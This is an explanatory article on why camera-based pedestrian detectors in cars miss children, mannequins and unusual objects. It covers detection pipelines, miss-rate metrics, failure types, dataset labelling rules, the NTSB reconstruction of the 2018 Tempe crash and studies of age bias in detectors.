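# How vision-based detectors miss children, mannequins and unusual objects

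## How a camera system detects people, and three ways it can fail

A vision-based detector is a program that finds objects in camera images and marks each one with a box and a class, such as "person" or "car". Carmakers use detectors for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Robotaxi companies use them in cars with no driver, usually alongside radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

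A vision-based detector learns what people look like from examples. Annotators draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images, and training adjusts the program until its own boxes match theirs. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that learned detectors have replaced older ones that relied on features engineers designed by hand. A learned detector can only output the classes on its list, and it is more likely to find members of a class that resemble its training examples. Small children, people half hidden behind parked cars, mannequins and mattresses are all difficult for such a detector. It is hard to know how badly detectors in cars on sale today handle these cases, because manufacturers publish little about them and most of the available numbers come from open research models.

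### From image to brakes

Suppose a car's front camera takes a picture of a woman standing at the kerb. The picture enters the detector as a grid of pixels, each a set of numbers for colour and brightness. A neural network called the backbone turns this grid into features, numbers that describe patterns in each part of the image. Its early layers respond to simple things like edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, which might correspond to a leg or a wheel.

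The detector uses the features to produce candidate boxes, often thousands of them. Li and colleagues distinguish two designs. A two-stage detector proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. A one-stage detector, such as those in the popular YOLO family, does everything in a single pass, which makes it faster but less accurate. Both designs give each candidate box a score for each class. The box around the woman might get 0.91 for "person" and 0.02 for "bicycle".

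Most candidate boxes are worthless, so the system discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes will usually sit on the same woman, each shifted by a few pixels. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. (Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step.) Non-maximum suppression can delete a real person's box when two people stand close together, because their boxes also overlap heavily. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system for classifying pedestrian crossings, describes YOLO as relatively weak at separating groups and densely packed objects.

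A single image doesn't show an object's speed or direction, so a tracker links the object's boxes across successive frames. Planning software then predicts where the object will go. If its predicted path crosses the car's and a collision is near, the software applies the brakes.

The tracker also makes the system tolerant of brief errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that after one missed detection the car may briefly fail to brake, but it can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the miss persists as the car approaches, there is no room to compensate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where the tracker loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row and five more lead to a crash. At an assumed ten frames a second, the fourteen misses take 1.4 seconds.

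Some cars don't separate these steps. Gu and colleagues note the rise of end-to-end systems, which compute steering and braking directly from sensor data. Such a system doesn't have to output boxes, and without them it is harder to tell afterwards which step went wrong.

### Counting hits and misses

To measure a detector, researchers run it on images that annotators have already labelled and compare the two sets of boxes. They need a rule for when two boxes count as the same object, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

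IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They overlap in an area of 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels. The IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the person were half as wide and half as tall in the image, the same 10-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.33, and the prediction would not count as a match.

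The rest is counting. A true positive is a predicted box that matches a labelled person. A false positive is a predicted box that matches nobody, and Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, also count extra boxes on a person whom another box has already matched. A false negative is a labelled person without a matching box. The miss rate is the share of labelled people whom the detector fails to find:

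miss rate = false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The formula excludes people the annotators did not label, so the labelling rules affect the result. It also excludes false positives.

Now imagine a street image with five labelled people. The detector draws a well-placed box around each of them, with scores of 0.94, 0.86, 0.71, 0.42 and 0.18. It also draws "person" boxes around a litter bin (0.35), a shadow (0.15) and a poster (0.12). The result depends entirely on the threshold:

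| Confidence threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

Real detectors show the same effect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight of them on images from 31 European cities, with about 195,000 labelled pedestrians. ALFNet, a model built to detect pedestrians, missed 7% of them with no threshold, 44% at a threshold of 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, missed 1%, 8% and 11% at the same settings. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold. The same threshold can also be strict for one model and mild for another, because models can distribute their scores differently.

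Setting the threshold very low would create too many false positives. A car spends most of its time with nobody in its path, so even rare errors add up. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images, so one phantom pedestrian per 10,000 images would make three or four an hour. The tracker will filter out many of these, but a litter bin that looks like a person in one frame may well look like one in the next twenty. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) gives a similar example, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A driver following close behind may not be able to stop.

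Designers can keep a low threshold and require more evidence before braking, such as a detection in several frames in a row. This delays braking, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

### Three kinds of failure

When a car hits something it should have avoided, a missed detection by the camera system is only one possible explanation. This section uses three terms to distinguish the possible explanations.

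- A specification failure occurs when the system does what its makers designed or trained it to do, but the design, class list or labelling rule leaves out something that matters.
- A recognition failure occurs when something that belongs to a specified class is present and the detector does not report it, or reports it as something else.
- A response failure occurs when the system detects the object but the vehicle does not act on it in time.

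*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi crash that was clearly a response failure. The car was following a long articulated bus and drove into the back of it. The car had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking system ignored the rear half in favour of the front half, so a better detector would not have helped.

Safety engineers use two related terms from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. (ISO 26262 covers broken parts and software faults.) An "insufficiency of specification" is a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to" hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it. A "performance insufficiency" is a "limitation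 of the technical capability contributing to a hazardous behaviour", such as a sensor's limited range. Both definitions also cover a system's inability to guard against foreseeable misuse by the driver.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the two terms to object detectors. The specification is insufficient if engineers choose a detection range that is inadequate for the roads where the car will drive, and performance is insufficient if the detector finds too few of the obstacles in front of it. On this reading, a specification failure results from an insufficiency of specification, and a recognition failure usually results from a performance insufficiency.

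ISO's terms do not match the three kinds of failure exactly. The three kinds describe what went wrong in a particular event, while ISO's terms describe a standing weakness that can be harmless for years until some circumstance sets it off. ISO calls that circumstance a triggering condition, and *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists unusual road users, weather and glare as examples. ISO's "performance insufficiency" also covers more than recognition, since it includes slow computation and weak brakes. A response failure can therefore come from a performance insufficiency, such as weak brakes, or from an insufficiency of specification, such as a rule that makes the car wait too long.

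It can be hard to tell a recognition failure from a specification failure, as in an example from the standard that Gu and colleagues retell. Detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. If the makers meant "pedestrian" to include skateboarders, this is a recognition failure. If they deliberately limited the class to people at walking speed, the system worked as specified and the failure is in the specification. For a learned detector, there may be no document that shows which they intended, since the labelled images are often the most precise statement of what the makers wanted.

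Specification failures are also harder to look for. A team can measure how often a detector misses the classes on its list, but this doesn't show which classes are missing from the list. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds a similar gap in ISO 21448, which gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification.

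### A test with three questions

Three questions, asked in order, sort out most cases:

1. Was the thing in a class that the system was meant to find? If it was not, and it mattered, the specification failed.
2. Did the detector report it as a member of that class? If the thing belonged to the class and the answer is no, recognition failed.
3. Did the vehicle act in time? If the system had detected the thing early enough and the answer is no, the response failed.

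Suppose a toddler crawls across a residential street in front of a car. The makers meant "person" to include crawling children, so the specification is correct. The detector produces a box around the child but gives it a score of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it, which is a recognition failure. The score then rises above the threshold when the car is 10 metres away and moving at 30 km/h. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 5 metres, but the software waits one second to confirm the detection, which is a response failure. The car travels 8.3 metres in that second, then brakes and hits the child at about 24 km/h. Earlier detection or a shorter wait would have prevented the collision.

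A mannequin in a shop window raises the opposite problem, because the detector reports a person, with a score of 0.9, where there is none. If the class list has no entry for artificial human figures, such as statues and dolls, and the training images contained hardly any, the detector has done what it was trained to do, which is mark things shaped like people. The fault is then in the specification. If the makers had added such a class, the same output would be a recognition failure, because the detector would have assigned an object to the wrong class. Either mistake is harmless if the car drives past, but it matters if the car brakes hard for a figure behind glass. In that case the third question has to be reversed, because the right action was to do nothing.

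The third case is a mattress lying in the lane. The class list contains cars, trucks, bicycles and people, but no mattresses, so the detector outputs nothing and the car drives into it. This is a specification failure, and lowering the threshold would not help, because the detector has no mattress class to score. The car might still avoid the mattress if a radar or lidar detects an object there. If the planning software then gives the unidentified object too little weight and does not brake, a response failure follows the specification failure.

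A similar combination killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car used lidar and radar as well as cameras, so we can learn little about cameras in particular from the crash, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it step by step. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 mph and needed about 28 metres to stop at its maximum automated braking, not counting the distance covered while the brakes built up.

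The system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times, but never as a pedestrian. This was a recognition failure, but the NTSB traced it to the specification, which did not take jaywalking pedestrians into account. Each time the classification changed, the system also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

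Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. Uber also let the car brake as hard as the system permitted, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

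## What detectors are told to count as a person

Uber's test car in Tempe had a class for pedestrians but never classified the woman it hit as one. Engineers decide what such a class covers. For a learned detector, they do this mostly through annotation rules, the written instructions on what to draw a box around and how to label it.

Public datasets have different rules on whether a man in a wheelchair, a woman sitting on a kerb or a mannequin in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. Most cases, such as an adult walking along a pavement, are so clear that they hardly need a rule.

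### Who counts in which dataset

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, labelled about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images, most of them from German cities. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, labelled more than 238,000 people in 31 European cities. *nuScenes* (2020) has 23 labels for road users and objects, which its standard detection task merges into a shorter list. The three treat the same figure quite differently:

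| | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | nuScenes detection task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child on foot | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Seated person | separate category | labelled, with a "sitting-lying" tag | no separate class |
| Cyclist | rider | rider, with a second box for the bicycle | no separate class for riders |
| Wheelchair user | no wheelchair category | rider | "void" |
| Poster or reflection | ignore region | separate class | no class |
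| Statue or mannequin | ignore region | not named in the rule | no class |

Wheelchair users fare worst, because the nuScenes detection task excludes the wheelchair label. The label's full name places it under pedestrians, next to adults and children, but the task converts it to "void", along with strollers and personal mobility devices, so a detector trained for that task isn't taught to find any of them. The dataset also has few examples of them. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's contents, lists 503 labels for wheelchairs, 1,072 for strollers and 395 for personal mobility devices, together less than 0.2% of all labels.

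Braun and colleagues label wheelchair users as riders, in the same group as people on motorbikes. This is defensible, because a wheelchair changes a person's outline and the way they move. However, an engineer who trains a detector on the pedestrian class alone will leave out wheelchair users, perhaps without noticing.

The rules for cyclists vary just as much. According to Braun and colleagues, the older Caltech dataset, for years one of the two established benchmarks, has no labels for cyclists or other riders. Waymo labels vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images of its Open Dataset, and gives the detailed rules in a separate labelling specification. Motorcyclists have no class of their own in these camera labels, but they do in Waymo's segmentation labels.

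Datasets disagree less about children. The nuScenes annotators label children separately from adults, but the detection task merges the two. CityPersons categorizes people by posture, and EuroCity Persons by whether they are riding something, so neither set of categories records age. All three count a child on foot as a pedestrian. If a detector trained on these labels misses that child, the failure is in recognition rather than in how the class was defined.

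Loose wording can also exclude people by accident. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a newer driving dataset, defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot", which includes walking and running. Read literally, this excludes a man asleep on a bench. The labelling company Scale's documentation has a wider definition that covers sitting people, children and babies. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 78 datasets of traffic scenes and lists inconsistent or insufficient annotation among their recurring limitations.

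Annotators also need a rule for artificial people, which look like members of the class but are not. Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators to search every image for "fake humans" such as statues, mannequins, posters and reflections, and to mark them as ignore regions. *WiderPerson* (2019), a dataset of much denser crowds, has a similar rule. Braun and colleagues gave posters and reflections their own class so that users of the data can decide how to treat them, but did not say whether mannequins belong in it.

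### What an ignore region does in training

An ignore region is a labelled area that counts neither as a person to be found nor as background. Annotators use it mainly for doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues describe areas where the annotator can't tell whether a person is present, and groups whose members the annotator can't tell apart. Braun and colleagues also use ignore regions for people less than 20 pixels tall.

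During training, the detector produces candidate boxes for an image, and the training program compares each one with the annotators' boxes. A candidate that overlaps a labelled person well becomes an example of a person. The rest are possible examples of background, and the program usually uses only a sample of them because there are so many. It then adjusts the detector to score the people higher and the background lower. The program leaves out any candidate that lies in an ignore region.

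Leaving ignore regions out improves the detector. The standard code for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, treated these regions as background. When Zhang and colleagues changed the code to exclude them, the detector's miss rate on Caltech, averaged over a range of confidence thresholds, fell from 12.7% to 11.4%.

A mannequin is a different matter, because the annotator knows perfectly well what it is. Suppose that a detector in training gives a shop-window mannequin a "person" score of 0.9. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the correction to the detector's raw output is proportional to the target minus the score. The target is 1 for a person and 0 for background:

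| The annotator's label | Target | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Ignore region | none | 0 |

If annotators label a mannequin in a training image "person", training adjusts the detector only slightly, because its output is already close to that label. After many such images, the detector will classify anything with a human shape as a person. It is then unlikely to miss a real person who looks like a mannequin, but the car may brake for mannequins in shop windows.

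If the label is "background", the correction is nine times as large and in the opposite direction. The detector then has to find a visual difference between mannequins and people, perhaps a missing head, a glossy surface or a pane of glass. None of these is reliable. A detector that gives lower scores to figures behind glass may also miss a woman waiting in a glass bus shelter, and it may fail to respond to the mannequins that stand in for people in road tests. Training also treats any object that annotators leave unlabelled as background, usually without anyone having decided this.

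An ignore region gives the detector no correction, so it doesn't teach the detector to ignore mannequins. The detector's response depends on what it has learned from everything else, and because a mannequin looks a lot like a person, the score will probably stay high. Lookalikes are a problem in practice. Braun and colleagues examined the errors of the detector that did best overall in their tests and found that posters, reflections and clothes were the main things it mistook for pedestrians.

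Whether training ignores something or labels it as a person can make a large difference to how often a detector misses it. Braun and colleagues trained two versions of Faster R-CNN with the same settings, except that one ignored people who were 40% to 80% hidden and the other learned from them as people. On people hidden to that degree, the first version had an average miss rate of 50.8% and the second had 34.2%. On people who were mostly visible, the two were almost equal, at 7.4% and 7.9%.

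The CityPersons rules leave a similar gap for seated people, who make up about 5% of the people in the dataset, or some 1,750. Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline detectors only on mostly visible pedestrians, and skipped seated people and cyclists. The training therefore treated seated people neither as pedestrians nor as background. Whether the detectors find a seated person depends on how closely that person resembles a standing one.

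### How the class decided the path in Tempe

An object's class can also determine how the rest of the system predicts its movement. Uber's software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but assigned no goal to an object classed as "other". It predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions, but erased those positions when the object's class changed.

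The woman was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
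| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed her class, except the last, it treated her as stationary again. When it kept the same class for long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would move with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her.

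Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have saved her. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict from these pedestrians' speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

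The failure in Tempe was largely one of specification, though recognition failed too. The software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, which was understandable because she was pushing one. Scale's documentation has a label for this case, "Pedestrian with Object", but Uber's software had no equivalent. The software then followed rules, written by engineers, that turned a wrong class into a wrong predicted path. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected that she was moving steadily across the road, however it classified her.

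Pedestrians were not unusual on this road either. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 in 24 hours in June 2018 on a stretch of about 500 feet with no sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path. It also had four signs telling people to use the crosswalk, which suggests that people were crossing there.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among several contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known kinds of limitation in its system, including the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path.

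Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that, in its own simulation, the new version correctly classified the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had improved both the classification and the rules for predicting paths, so we can't tell from the simulation how much each change contributed.

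### Can anyone write a complete specification?

Uber could have added jaywalkers to its design, and nuScenes could have kept wheelchair users in its detection task. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, that such repairs will never be finished. Engineers use machine learning for vision because they can't write clear rules for it. They therefore have no complete specification to check a detector against, and their tests can only sample the endless variety in how people look. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from the same difficulty.

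The argument that a complete specification is impossible is convincing for pixels but less so for classes. A program can't use a short definition like "every living human being outside a car" to work out whether a patch of an image shows a human being, but annotators can use it to decide what to label, and it covers wheelchair users, jaywalkers and people asleep on benches. The lack of a complete specification therefore doesn't justify a class that leaves out people anyone would recognize as people.

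A useful test is a six-year-old dressed as a robot for Halloween, with one cardboard box over her body, another over her head, and only her shoes showing. She is a person under any sensible definition, but a detector's training data may well include no one like her.

Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo have proposed partial specifications, which state some properties that a correct output must have without defining the whole class. One source of such properties is the safety requirement for the whole car. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out that safety requirements apply to the car while performance requirements apply to the detector, and they offer a template for an argument that connects the two.

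*Safe AI* (2022) describes a way to derive one from the other. Let S be the safety requirement for the whole system. Engineers work backwards through the controller, the part that steers and brakes, to find every perception output that would let it satisfy S. This set is the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S), and the perception component must always stay within it:

for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

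Suppose the controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared for any obstacle reported in its path, after a delay of half a second. At 50 km/h the car needs about 21 metres to stop. The perception system must then report anything the size of a small child in the car's path, whether or not it is a person, before the car is within 21 metres of it. *Safe AI* presents the method as initial ideas that still need testing on real systems.

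A related proposal, the perception contract, allows for error. For each true state of the car and its surroundings, the contract gives a set of outputs the perception system may produce. Engineers can then prove that the car stays safe, for example within its lane, as long as the actual outputs stay within these sets. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that engineers have to check this condition with data, because real perception systems are too complex for a proof. If the data include no children dressed as robots, the check gives little assurance about such children.

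The requirement to report any child-sized obstacle covers the girl in the boxes, whether the system classifies her as a person or a parcel. But reporting her is not enough while she is still on the pavement, because a child may run into the road and a parcel won't. A car that treats her as an unknown stationary object could repeat one of the mistakes made in Tempe. To predict her movement properly, the system needs either the right class or a record of how she has been moving. A partial specification could require that record too, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

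**Requirements based on human performance.** Hu and colleagues suggest using people as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the system's either. To make this testable, they measured how much change people can tolerate. They altered photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost and lower contrast, and expressed the size of each visible, degrading change as

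Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives the alteration. A Δv of 0 means no harmful change, and values near 1 mean that little is left. About 2,000 online participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". Hu and colleagues then looked for the point at which accuracy dropped significantly. For frost this was a Δv of 0.84, so a vision system's accuracy on frosted images up to that point should be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement, which needs no correct labels, is that the system should go on giving the same answers as before.

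The check is strict. Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on images with added noise. Its accuracy was only 0.45 percentage points lower than on the originals, but it failed because a drop of up to 1.45 points was within the margin of error. The experiment tested car recognition, though, and the limits apply only to images similar to those the participants saw. Setting such limits for pedestrians would require running the experiment again.

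Both requirements compare a system with its own performance on unaltered images, so a detector that misses the child in the robot suit in a clear photograph can pass even if it also misses her in a frosted one. Her costume doesn't count as an alteration either, because Δv is designed for changes such as blur and noise, which degrade the picture without changing the scene.

One could extend the idea by showing people photographs of children in costumes for 200 milliseconds and requiring detectors to find every child the participants recognise. This would work well for a child in a witch's hat with her face showing. But many participants might see only boxes when shown the girl in the boxes, and the detector would then not be required to find her. A driver on Halloween has more clues, including her walk, the date and the other children around her. Annotators also have more time, so they can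 study the image until they notice her shoes and label her as a person.

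## Why children are missed more often than adults

Detectors miss children much more often than adults, even though most children on the street wear ordinary clothes and the main public datasets label them as pedestrians. Four studies using quite different kinds of detectors have found this gap, but its cause is less certain.

### How large the gap is

In the largest of these tests, Li and colleagues ran eight publicly available detectors on four sets of street images: CityPersons, EuroCity Persons by day, EuroCity Persons by night, and BDD100k, a driving dataset from the United States. Two annotators independently marked each person as a child or an adult, judging by build, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The annotators labelled only the "reasonable subset", meaning people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children.

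On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. Li and colleagues write that the miss rate is "20.14% higher" for children, which is easy to misread because the difference is in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate is 85% higher.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
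| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN missed about one adult in 19 and one child in four. It and Cascade R-CNN found the most people of both ages, but they also had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates. This can happen because a detector that finds nearly all the easy people makes most of its remaining errors on hard ones, and many of those are children. The last four detectors in the table are specialised for pedestrians, and they missed so many adults that a miss rate five times as high for children would exceed 100%.

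The gap in miss rates between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It was also far larger than the average gaps for sex (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points). A single score for all pedestrians would barely show it, because there were 33 adults for every child.

The detectors missed a larger share of both adults and children at night. By day, they missed 18.80% of adults and 41.25% of children, a gap of 22.45 percentage points. At night, they missed 37.72% and 63.20%, a gap of 25.48 points. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap of 20.14 points. The published rates imply that only 12% of the children appeared in night images, compared with about 26% of the adults, and this difference narrows the overall gap because people are harder to detect at night. With the same mix of day and night images as the adults, the children's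 miss rate would have been about 47% and the overall gap about 23 points.

It isn't clear, though, that darkness widens the gap, because the night figures come from only 71 children. If each detector had found two more of them, the gap at night would have been almost the same as during the day.

An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found the same pattern in older detectors, most of which used hand-designed features. Brandão added age labels to the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs from streets and other urban places, and compared the published results of 33 detection methods on them. The miss rate was higher for children in 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the 24 best. On average, it was about 1.3 times as high for children as for adults, a difference of around 4 percentage points. The ratio was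 1.4 for the 24 best methods and 1.83 for the single best, so here too the more accurate detectors had more uneven errors.

The sample was small, with about 41 children (7%) among the 589 people in the test images, and Brandão did all the labelling himself. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the significance test compared methods that were all run on the same 41 children. The result is good evidence that many methods have difficulty detecting these particular children, but weaker evidence about children in general. The photographs were also not taken from cars.

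### Fewer pixels and less room to brake

The simplest explanation for the gap is that children are small. The height of a person in an image depends on three things:

pixel height = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels measures how strongly the lens and sensor together magnify the scene. A longer focal length makes people larger in the image but narrows the view. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.75 metres and a child of 1 metre have these heights:

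| Distance | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 35 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 35 m | 50 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 20 m | 88 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 10 m | 175 pixels | 100 pixels |

Width shrinks along with height, so a child with the same proportions as the adult fills only about a third as many pixels. The detector then loses more detail because its backbone combines neighbouring pixels, and a single position in the later layers often covers a square 16 or 32 pixels on a side. A child 50 pixels tall spans about three of the smaller squares, or fewer than two of the larger ones.

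A car at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, assuming as before a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The adult reaches 50 pixels at 35 metres, so the system has 14 metres, or one second of driving, to detect them before it is too late to stop. The child reaches 50 pixels at 20 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. If the delay is a full second, the car needs 28 metres, and at that distance the child is 36 pixels tall.

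Li and colleagues counted only people at least 50 pixels tall. With this camera, a 1-metre child would reach that height only when a car at 50 km/h was already too close to stop. Their average miss rate of 43.89% therefore leaves out the youngest children at the distances where detecting them would help most, and detectors probably do worse there. Older children leave a car more room to brake, since a 1.4-metre child reaches 50 pixels at 28 metres.

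Focal length varies widely between real cameras. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, describe a dataset recorded with colour and thermal cameras on the roof of a car, and apply the same formula to the thermal ones. At 50 metres, a 1.75-metre adult is 28.8 pixels tall on one thermal camera and 40.8 on the other, while a 1-metre child is 16.5 and 23.3 pixels tall. Those values correspond to focal lengths of about 820 and 1,170 pixels. The colour camera's lens and resolution imply about 1,750 pixels, enough to make the child 50 pixels tall at 35 metres. But its view is only 45 degrees wide, so a child who runs in from the side may not enter the picture until late.

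### Testing the proposed causes

Researchers have suggested four causes: children fill fewer pixels, appear rarely in training data, move and hold themselves in more varied ways, and tend to be close to adults. The cause matters because a car's camera captures the same child in many successive images. If a detector misses a child only because she is small in the image, it will detect her as the car gets closer, though possibly too late. But it may keep missing her even at close range if it has learned too little about how children look.

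Children usually take up fewer pixels than adults in an image. The most direct test of whether this matters is in *Age Should Not Matter* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2022). Kogure and colleagues relabelled the INRIA images, counting everyone under 15 as a child, and used SSD, a one-stage detector that resizes every image to a fixed square before looking for people. They compared squares of 150, 300 and 600 pixels a side. Larger squares greatly reduced the miss rate, and with the smallest square the detector did very badly on children. They trained the detector on equal numbers of adults and children for this comparison, but it had already learned from a much larger collection in which children were rare. They concluded that the difference in box size between children and adults is one of the main reasons children are missed more often.

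In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could fill a town with one type of pedestrian and then repeat the drive with another. DETR did worse on child-sized figures at every level of fog. The largest difference in recall (the share of people found) between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear air and about 5 points in the thickest fog, where the detector did badly on everyone. When they sorted the pedestrians into near, middle and far groups, the difference between children and adults disappeared in the near group.

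This result would be expected if children were missed only because they fill fewer pixels, but the comparison by distance is rough. It uses the detector's average confidence in the people it found, which leaves out the people it missed. The three distance groups are also broad, and within the far group a child still fills fewer pixels than an adult. Only three simulated figures represented each body size.

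Other evidence suggests that size is not the only reason children are missed more often. Kogure and colleagues noticed that their detector also missed some people with fairly large boxes. In the data of Li and colleagues, the gap between children and adults is 20 points even though everyone is at least 50 pixels tall. That minimum removes the smallest figures, but adults' boxes still tended to be larger than children's, which were never more than 400 pixels tall.

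**The datasets contain few children.** Only 2.9% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age were children. Brandão notes that 18% of the population of France, where the INRIA pictures come from, was under 15 in 2018, and that children are often in school during the day. The 50-pixel minimum exaggerates the shortage, because adults meet it from much further away than children do, but there is little doubt that children are scarce in the data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, also reports that standard datasets have too few children and lack age labels.

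It is harder to show that this scarcity causes the misses. When Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from their test images, the gap stayed about the same, so it was not a by-product of having so many more adults in the test. The experiment did not test the effect of training, because the detectors did not change.

Kogure and colleagues added mirror images of the children in their training data and retrained the detector at three settings. At two settings, it missed fewer adults but just as many children, so the gap between their miss rates grew. At the third, it missed fewer of both. They concluded that the amount of data on children is not directly relevant to the gap.

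This conclusion goes too far. A mirrored picture shows the same child with the same clothes, posture and background, so mirroring added pictures without adding any new children. Another of their experiments points the other way. They enlarged the collection that the detector first learns from, adding people whom an earlier version of the detector had found in a large set of photographs of places. Misses then fell by up to 3.9 percentage points for children and only 0.4 for adults. The gap, which had been about 6 to 9 points depending on the settings, shrank to between 4 and 6. (They report standard deviations, which for two groups are half the gap.) The added people were of all ages, so perhaps variety in the training pictures matters more than the number of children.

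The researchers also checked whether the detector represents children differently from adults. They plotted the features it computes for each person in two dimensions and found children and adults thoroughly mixed. This is weak evidence that the features are alike, since a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in them and could easily hide a difference that affects detection.

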